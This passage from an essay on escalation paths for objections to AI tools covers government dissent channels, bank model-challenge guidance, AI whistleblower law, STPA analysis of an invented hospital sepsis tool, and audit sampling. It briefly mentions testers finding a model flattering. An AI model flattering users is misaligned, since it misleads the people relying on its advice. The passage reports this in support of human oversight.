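A better argument for dissent channels is that they leave a written record. In July 2021, 23 employees at the US embassy in Kabul used the Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse quickly and to urge a faster evacuation. Kabul fell on 15 August, at least nine days before a reply would normally have been due. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told Congress that he had read the message and replied. Members of a House committee later read it, after threatening to hold him in contempt.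 By contrast, Robodebt's lawyers left advice in draft, and the Dutch memo did not reach later inquiries for years.

A record of dissent helps only if people can find it. The public, declassified State Department dissents are all at least 35 years old. The NRC publishes summaries of its decisions on differing professional opinions and may release the key records if the filer asks. Making dissents visible may also encourage staff. Harrison notes that the Food and Drug Administration's survey results improved after it made differing opinions much easier to see.

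A duty to answer objections can improve a decision without reversing it. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, heard their objections but chose to launch. He reasoned that the foam threatened the shuttle more than the crew, who could wait at the space station for rescue. The two officials had their objections recorded and did not take them further. Discovery returned safely.

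The dissent did not change the decision, but the decision maker knew about the objections, unlike the senior officials responsible for Challenger, and gave a reason that other people could check. Discovery's safe landing does not show that the dissenters were wrong, because even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 100, the shuttle would have had a 99 percent chance of returning safely.

The available outcome data are not enough to show whether these channels improve decisions. If 2 of an agency's 10 filings in one year changed a decision, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. After ten such years, the range would still be about 13 to 29 percent, and nobody would know whether the changes improved the decisions or whether the rejected objections were mistaken. The figures would also omit disputes that managers settled to avoid a filing.

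Agency records can show basic facts, such as whether filers got a reply and how long it took. Harrison's project collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's channels and checked them against the agency's tracking systems. The data confirmed that the process was slow, but the systems had no data for testing the other concerns. If an organization also kept each objection with its reply, readers could at least see whether the reply addressed the objection.

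### Effective challenge in banks

A dissent channel depends on somebody deciding to object. American bank regulators recommend making it part of somebody's job to question a model, an arrangement they call effective challenge. Their 2011 guidance said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, similarly calls for challengers with enough expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

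A review group needs expertise, independence and authority to challenge an AI tool effectively. In a hospital that uses a dosing tool, the vendor's engineers understand the tool but have a reason to defend it. The dialysis nurses understand their patients and have nothing to gain from the sale, but they cannot change the settings. A finance director could cancel the contract but could not judge whether the doses are right. A group with a kidney specialist, an independent statistician and the authority to suspend the tool on one ward would come much closer to effective challenge.

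This is a way to handle objections to a system as a whole. Under the guidance, the people who use a model can give useful feedback and question unexpected results, but they have no right to a reply. A loan officer who thinks a credit model has misjudged one customer still needs an ordinary way to appeal that decision. If many officers report the same problem, the challengers should have the evidence and the standing to act on it.

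The guidance is weaker than the term "effective challenge" suggests. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators also say that the quality of a model's validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on how risk management is organized. Rigor matters, but a rigorous reviewer who reports to the model's builder may still find it hard to recommend withdrawing the model.

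The guidance covers a machine learning model that predicts loan defaults, but not a language model that writes an assessment of a borrower, because it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also excludes simple rule-based software. Banks are supposed to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems themselves. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

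### What employees of AI companies can report

The laws and policies for AI companies deal mostly with serious danger or broken rules. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models. It newly protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority that the developer has violated the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

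Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter, except any the report accuses. This duty to respond is firmer than the State Department's. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about the reports employees make, which should provide some of the first figures on how much these channels are used.

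The law would still not cover many reasonable objections. The OpenAI testers who thought a new model felt "slightly off" in 2025 had noticed something important, but a flattering chatbot would not normally meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. They would have needed evidence of a much more serious danger or of a breach of the act.

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with such a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously and exchange messages with officials. EU protection against retaliation for these reports was due to start on 2 August 2026. The tool is for breaches of the law, so an employee who merely thinks a model gives poor advice would need another channel.

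Company policies can go further, because a company can choose to accept any kind of concern, but the published ones have also concentrated on breaches. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, deals mainly with suspected violations of law or company policy. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of those rules, with a route to the board for reports about the official in charge. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

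None of this helps most people who disagree with an AI recommendation, because they work for the organizations that use the tools. SB 53 does not protect a nurse in a California hospital who reports that a dosing tool is unsafe. An older state law forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about unsafe care, but it does not require the hospital to send the nurse's complaint to someone who can change the tool.

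## How to build an escalation path that keeps objections visible

A hospital can decide for itself that a nurse's complaint about a tool must reach someone who can change the tool. It then needs an escalation path, a defined set of steps for moving an objection to people with more authority. Before designing one, the hospital should find out where objections get lost now, and safety engineers have a method for this.

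### Finding the gaps

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed the accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organization controls the level below by giving instructions, setting rules or changing equipment, and it needs feedback to know whether these controls are working. Whoever is in control acts on a picture of the situation, known as a process model, and according to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, accidents often occur when that picture is wrong. *STPA Handbook* explains that unsafe interactions can cause an accident even if no component has failed. Kenwood came close to such an accident, since the reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, the notices went out and the police came promptly.

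The hazard analysis based on STAMP is called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), and Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out its steps. They are easiest to follow on an example. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that watches patients' vital signs and alerts nurses to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool treats a fast pulse as an important sign. Nurses have noticed that it misses patients on beta blockers, which are drugs that slow the heart. (The hospital and the tool are invented.)

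1. Decide which losses to prevent. Here they are harm from sepsis that staff missed and harm from treating sepsis that a patient didn't have. The hazard is that the tool keeps running with a fault that nurses have noticed but nobody with authority over the tool knows about.
2. Draw the control structure. A committee decides which wards use the tool, a technical team adjusts its settings, ward managers decide how nurses should respond to alerts, and nurses and doctors treat the patients. For feedback, nurses accept or dismiss each alert, ward managers see the monthly dismissal rate, the technical team gets help desk tickets, and the committee gets a quarterly report from the vendor.
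3. List the ways in which each control action could be unsafe. STPA uses four types, shown below for the committee's power to change or suspend the tool.
4. Work out how each of these could come about.

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The committee leaves the settings alone while the tool misses patients on beta blockers |
| Taken when it causes harm | The committee makes the tool less sensitive to reduce false alarms, and it misses more patients |
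| Too early or too late | The committee acts three months after the first nurse objects |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Nurses stop doing extra manual checks before anyone has tested the repair |

In the first row, the committee does nothing because it believes the tool catches nearly every case, and the vendor's report, which covers alerts, gives it no reason to doubt this. The nurses know the tool misses more than that, but the software only lets them comment on an alert, and a missed patient doesn't trigger one. A nurse can still call the help desk, which forwards the complaint to the vendor and closes the ticket when the vendor replies. The drawing makes two additions fairly obvious: a way to report a missed patient, and a route from the help desk to the committee.

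STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and it depends on an accurate drawing. If managers draw only the official procedure, they will leave out people like the Kenwood principal, who was not supposed to do anything with an alert. Nurses should therefore help to draw it. Leveson (2003) reported that STPA was more complete than a fault tree analysis, an older method that traces combinations of failures, and also applied STPA to the organizational side of a public water system. However, Leveson was assessing a method she invented, and no study cited here uses it to trace objections to an AI tool.

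### The record of one objection

The hospital could give each objection a record like this one:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 217, 3 March, 2:40 a.m. |
| Nurse's judgment before seeing the tool's | Probably sepsis |
| Tool's output | No alert |
| Objection in the nurse's words | "Grey, confused, blood pressure dropping. Pulse only 84 because she's on a beta blocker. Second one this month." |
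| Ward manager, 3 March | "Agree. Doctor started antibiotics at 2:55." |
| Technical team, 5 March | "Tool worked as designed. Suggest closing." |
| 10 March | No accepted reply by the deadline, so the objection moves to the committee |
| Group | Joined with 171 and 204: "misses patients on beta blockers" |
| Committee's reply, 17 March | "Upheld. We checked 40 patients on beta blockers who had sepsis, and the tool missed 15. Nurses will check these patients by hand until we have tested new settings." |

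At an ordinary help desk, the 5 March comment would probably have ended the matter. The comment was true, since the tool did work as designed, but the nurse was objecting to the design itself.

If nurses record their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, the hospital can see disagreements that would otherwise disappear. The experiments described earlier support this order, because people who saw algorithmic advice before forming a view adopted it more often. Urgent alerts should still appear immediately. The hospital could ask nurses for a single tap, "worried" or "not worried", when they take routine measurements, and skip it in emergencies.

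Numbering each objection lets the nurse ask what happened to number 217, and lets an auditor notice if the register jumps from 216 to 218. Intermediaries can add comments but can't delete or rewrite anything, so the committee can compare a comment like "tool worked as designed" with what the nurse wrote. If someone has to remove a patient's name from the copy that circulates, the hospital should keep the original too.

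The deadline should depend on how quickly harm builds up. If the tool misses two patients a week, it will miss about nine more during a 30-day wait. But people can meet a deadline with an empty reply, and Fujitsu's helpdesk closed one of Lee Castleton's calls in five minutes. So the clock should keep running until the objector accepts the reply or someone outside the line of command confirms that it answers the objection. A useful reply states what the reviewers checked and which parts of the objection they accept. Some dissent channels already require written replies.

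The committee should see the objections next to the tool's performance. Its monthly page might show that the tool caught 91 percent of confirmed sepsis cases, and that staff have 14 open objections, the oldest 26 days old, while 9 others were upheld and 22 rejected. The committee needs both because it can't tell from the 91 percent that the missed patients have a drug in common, or from the number of objections how many patients the tool has helped.

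A register of objections also records who objected, so a badly designed one could make staff feel watched, as the Allegheny County workers did. The hospital could report totals by ward and topic and let only a small office see the names, so that it can phone the nurse with questions. This won't hide much on a ward with four nurses, where everyone can guess who wrote an objection.

No study cited here tests whether numbering, locked wording, deadlines or reasoned replies increase the share of objections that reach a decision maker. The case for these measures rests mostly on failures that occurred without them.

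### Turning single cases into a question about the tool

Number 217 began as a case-level objection, which the doctor settled in 15 minutes by treating the patient. It became a system-level objection when somebody linked it to two others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, separates these two jobs. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient. In systemic oversight, developers look at results over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. The framework adds a compliance layer, where a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining. It also suggests that a compliance officer could monitor communication between frontline staff and developers. The same person could look after the register. The framework is a proposal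 and offers no evidence that hospitals organized this way catch more faults.

Somebody has to decide how many similar objections make a group. Suppose each of 20 wards files an average of one objection a month about missed patients, for unrelated reasons. If three objections from one ward in a month make a group, chance alone will produce an average of 1.6 groups a month. A threshold of five will produce only about one every 14 months by chance, but a real fault will take longer to reach it. If the first step is just to read the records side by side, which might take an hour, the lower threshold is probably better.

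A single person should still be able to file a system-level objection directly. Otherwise, a radiographer who works out that one scanner is causing the errors has to wait for two colleagues to notice the same problem.

People may try to game any threshold. Staff who dislike the tool could file ten objections about the same patient, so the hospital should count patients rather than objections. Managers who want a low count may quietly discourage their staff from filing, which is harder to deal with. The hospital shouldn't reward wards or the vendor for having few objections.

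Grouping objections can also help make care more consistent. If nurses on one ward learn to distrust the tool for patients on beta blockers and nurses on another do not, similar patients get different care. A committee that upholds a group of objections can give every ward the same instruction. The Australian escalation pathway for aged care doesn't allow this, because assessors can revise only one person's answers at a time.

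### Getting help before stopping the work

A nurse with a deteriorating patient can't wait a week for a committee. For urgent problems, factories have a cord above the production line that any worker can pull. It is mainly a way to call for help, though people often describe it as a way to stop the line. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's description, in which the worker pulls the cord, a lamp lights, and a supervisor hurries over while the line keeps moving to a fixed position. The line stops there only if they haven't solved the problem.

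Pulling the cord therefore does little harm if the worker turns out to be wrong. The design lowers two terms in the earlier inequality, the blame for a mistaken objection and the effort of making one. A hospital could copy it by letting a nurse who doubts the tool call a senior colleague, who would come within ten minutes. Meanwhile, care would continue and the tool would keep running for everyone else.

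A cord for stopping the line is useless if nobody responds when it is pulled. Lean Blog (2026) gives a firsthand account of a hospital whose "stop the line" system led to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. The same post cites advice not to install cords until there are people to respond to them. A hospital can easily test whether someone will respond by calling the number at three in the morning.

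Workers at a Toyota plant in Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled it twice a week, according to a BBC article discussed in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). The blog attributes the difference to trust. That is plausible, and two pulls a week is suspiciously few for a new truck plant. But the plants may also have differed in size, in what counted as a reason to pull the cord, and in whether workers could get help another way.

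Virginia Mason, a medical center in Seattle, adapted the cord for patient safety. In Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, one of the center's leaders recalls the fear that "we would never get the line started again". The chief executive, Gary Kaplan, insisted on it anyway and had executives, not supervisors, respond to the alerts. This removed several intermediaries, but it also created a lot of work as use grew. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that staff had filed 50,000 alerts by September 2014, and that the average reached 879, apparently per month, by the end of that year. If each alert took an hour, a month's alerts would occupy five or six people full time, and the center's goal was 1,000 a month. These are the center's own accounts, and the totals measure how much staff used the system, not whether it made patients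 safer.

### Permission to stop is not enough

Many dangerous industries give workers formal authority to stop unsafe work. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) ran focus groups on this authority and concluded, in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, that it needs support from the surrounding work environment. Their title suggests why, since the job still has to be done after a worker stops.

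*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes how a researcher rode along with six repair crews during three months at a water utility. The crews stopped jobs often and without much fuss, usually by handing the job to another crew. They found this easy when they could see it as the best way to get the job done, and they didn't regard it as a decision about safety. Written procedures sometimes led them to consider stopping but rarely to stop, because the next crew would have faced the same procedure.

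This suggests giving nurses another way to do the job, such as a manual sepsis check that any nurse can start without explaining what is wrong with the tool. But just as the utility's crews could stop work without making an objection, nurses could run the manual check whenever they distrusted the tool and never object to it. Patients would be safer, but the committee would not learn that nurses distrusted the tool. The software should therefore log each manual check automatically, so that somebody notices when one ward starts doing many of them.

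Stop-work policies can also harm the workers they are meant to protect. Havinga and colleagues point out that the policies often create a duty to stop, which lets managers blame a worker who carried on. A nurse who had the right to summon help and didn't could end up worse off than one who never had that right.

### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have also tried to teach staff to object more effectively. Under the two-challenge rule, for example, a person who gets no satisfactory answer raises the concern again before escalating it. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of cancer care staff, describes the rule as a mix of assertion and inquiry. It cites an experiment in which trainee anesthesiologists who learned the rule challenged other doctors more often and more effectively in simulated operations.

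*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) found no significant benefit from a 50-minute workshop in a randomized trial with experienced anesthesiologists. The trial compared 35 who took the workshop before a simulated operation with 36 who took it afterwards. The simulation gave them reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist, and the two groups did not differ significantly in any of these situations. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely.

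The trainees may have been easier to influence than doctors with settled habits. They also knew more about what to expect. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* notes that researchers in the successful experiment told participants they would have opportunities to practice speaking up. Longer programs may do better. Walther (2022) found that after a program combining simulation with online learning, staff reported more speaking up than a benchmark, but the study measured their perceptions rather than observing their behavior.

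The anesthesiologists' most common reasons for staying silent included uncertainty about the problem, respect for experience and the reaction they expected. A second opinion was one of the things that helped them speak up. An escalation path, unlike a workshop, can provide one at any hour.

Sometimes staff object clearly and it makes no difference. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient at a 691-bed American hospital whose heart tracing showed that a rhythm drug would be dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists emphatically warned the cardiologist, who insisted on giving the drug, and the patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. No AI was involved, but a nurse who can't overturn a doctor's decision may also be unable to overturn one that an AI tool supports.

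The hospital responded with an ordered list of senior people staff could call immediately. At least a year later, the researchers surveyed the nursing staff. Of the 128 people whose answers they analyzed, 48 had at some time hesitated over a dangerous situation because they didn't know whom to contact beyond the doctor and their own supervisor. About a quarter had used the new list, but 47 percent were unsure how to use it, and more than a third had never heard of it. One reason may be that the copies posted at nursing stations left out the phone numbers.

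Only about 9 percent of the staff replied, and they may have been unusually interested in safety. The survey has no records of what happened when people called, so it can't show whether the list prevented harm. It does show that many of the people who need an escalation path can be unaware of it, even when the hospital's leaders fully support it.

### Auditing the objections that were stopped

If the path keeps every objection, an auditor can check the ones that intermediaries rejected or closed. The auditor reads a random sample and looks for valid objections that someone stopped by mistake. If a share $r$ of the stopped objections is valid, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one is

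$$1-(1-r)^n$$

With $r = 0.05$ and $n = 60$, this is 95.4 percent. The sample needs to be much larger if valid objections are rarer:

| Share of stopped objections that are valid | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95.4% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the register is complete, that the auditor picks individual objections at random, and that the auditor recognizes every valid objection. It also assumes a large pool. With a small pool, the sample is slightly more likely to include a valid objection. For example, if 10 of 200 stopped objections are valid, a sample of 60 has a 97 percent chance of including at least one.

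The biggest worry is that the auditor will fail to recognize valid objections. An auditor who recognizes only 60 percent of them has an 84 percent chance of finding at least one in the sample of 60, and would need to read 99 objections to bring that chance back to 95 percent. An auditor with no clinical training could easily accept a comment such as "Tool worked as designed." The auditor should read the original wording of each objection before the comments, and should not work for whoever stopped the objections.

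A sample of 60 is good for detecting a problem but gives only a rough estimate of its size. If the auditor finds one valid objection, the true share could plausibly be between almost zero and 9 percent. If the auditor finds none, it could still be nearly 5 percent. That is too uncertain for a sepsis tool, so the hospital should have someone read every stopped objection that alleges serious harm and sample the rest. No study cited here tests such an audit on objections to AI.

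### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. If these organizations have reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the act defines, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities.

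These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

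The sepsis tool would probably fall under the 2028 date as a medical device. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) reported that the amendments kept such devices in the high-risk category. However, a separate proposal would exempt them from the high-risk requirements, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). The European Commission could later reapply those requirements to some of the devices.

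Neither article requires an organization to pass a worker's objection to senior people. Article 14 covers the ability to override the tool, but a nurse could do so every night without the committee learning of it. Article 26 comes closer, because a hospital can't suspend a dangerous tool unless someone with the power to do so knows about the danger. But it requires the hospital to report to the supplier and the authorities, once it has reason to see a risk. It doesn't specify whether a hospital "has reason" when only its night nurses do. The automatic logs may not help either, since they don't have to include a nurse's reason for thinking the tool missed someone.

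The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Senators Markey and Blumenthal on 9 October 2025, would go further. It would let health professionals promptly override an AI recommendation when they judge this right for the patient, and would forbid employers to punish them for it. The bill defines punishment broadly, including a poor performance review or a worse schedule. An employer could have to pay up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times as much for repeated ones. As of August 2026, LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) listed no action after the bill's introduction.

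The bill also covers system-level objections. Each employer would need a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers, that meets at least quarterly and reports its findings to the employer. The employer would have to review those findings and staff feedback about patterns such as outputs that need frequent overriding. This creates a duty to receive objections, which the EU articles lack. But the bill doesn't name a senior person who must read them, set a deadline, or require a reply.

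The bill's protection against surveillance would stop employers from sharing override data about a particular professional, or about a group small enough for people to infer who is in it. That would protect the four nurses on a small ward, but it could also keep their ward's override rate from the committee. The bill does let employers review how well the AI performs, so the committee could still look at missed cases by type of patient.

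### How strong the path should be

The rigor of an escalation path should depend on how much harm a wrong recommendation can do and whether anyone can undo it. A tool that suggests the order in which to answer routine letters does not need a full register with committees and audits.

This matters most for what happens while an objection is open. Let $q$ be the chance that the objection is valid, $H$ the harm from carrying on if it is valid, and $C$ the cost of pausing if it is mistaken. Pausing is better when

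$$qH > (1-q)C, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If missing a case of sepsis is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary manual check, the nurse should do the check whenever the objection has more than about a 2 percent chance of being right. Switching off the tool for a whole ward is a different matter, because other patients lose their alerts. If that cost is 25 on the same scale, the threshold rises to 33 percent. So a weak objection can justify a small precaution at once, and the hospital can wait for a group of similar cases before it does anything drastic. (The numbers are invented, and people will disagree about them.)

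| Recommendation | While the objection is open | First answer due | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which routine letter to answer first | Follow the tool | Within a month, in batches | The manager of the tool |
| Stopping someone's benefits | Keep paying | Within five working days | A reviewer outside the team that made the decision |
| No sign of sepsis | Check by hand and treat if necessary | Within ten minutes | The senior clinician on duty, with similar cases going to the committee |

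These deadlines are judgments, not research findings. The deadline for benefits is in the middle because the agency can pay arrears later, though this does little for someone who has lost their home in the meantime. Continuing to pay also costs money that the agency may never recover, and if everyone objected in order to keep their payments, the agency would need a faster review or a limit on how long payments continue.

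A weapon alert at a school doesn't fit the table, because neither sending officers nor pausing is a safe default. Sending armed police to a boy with a bag of crisps can end in a death, and so can ignoring a real gun. The dispatcher check that the Lawyers' Committee proposed after Kenwood would probably help more than either default.
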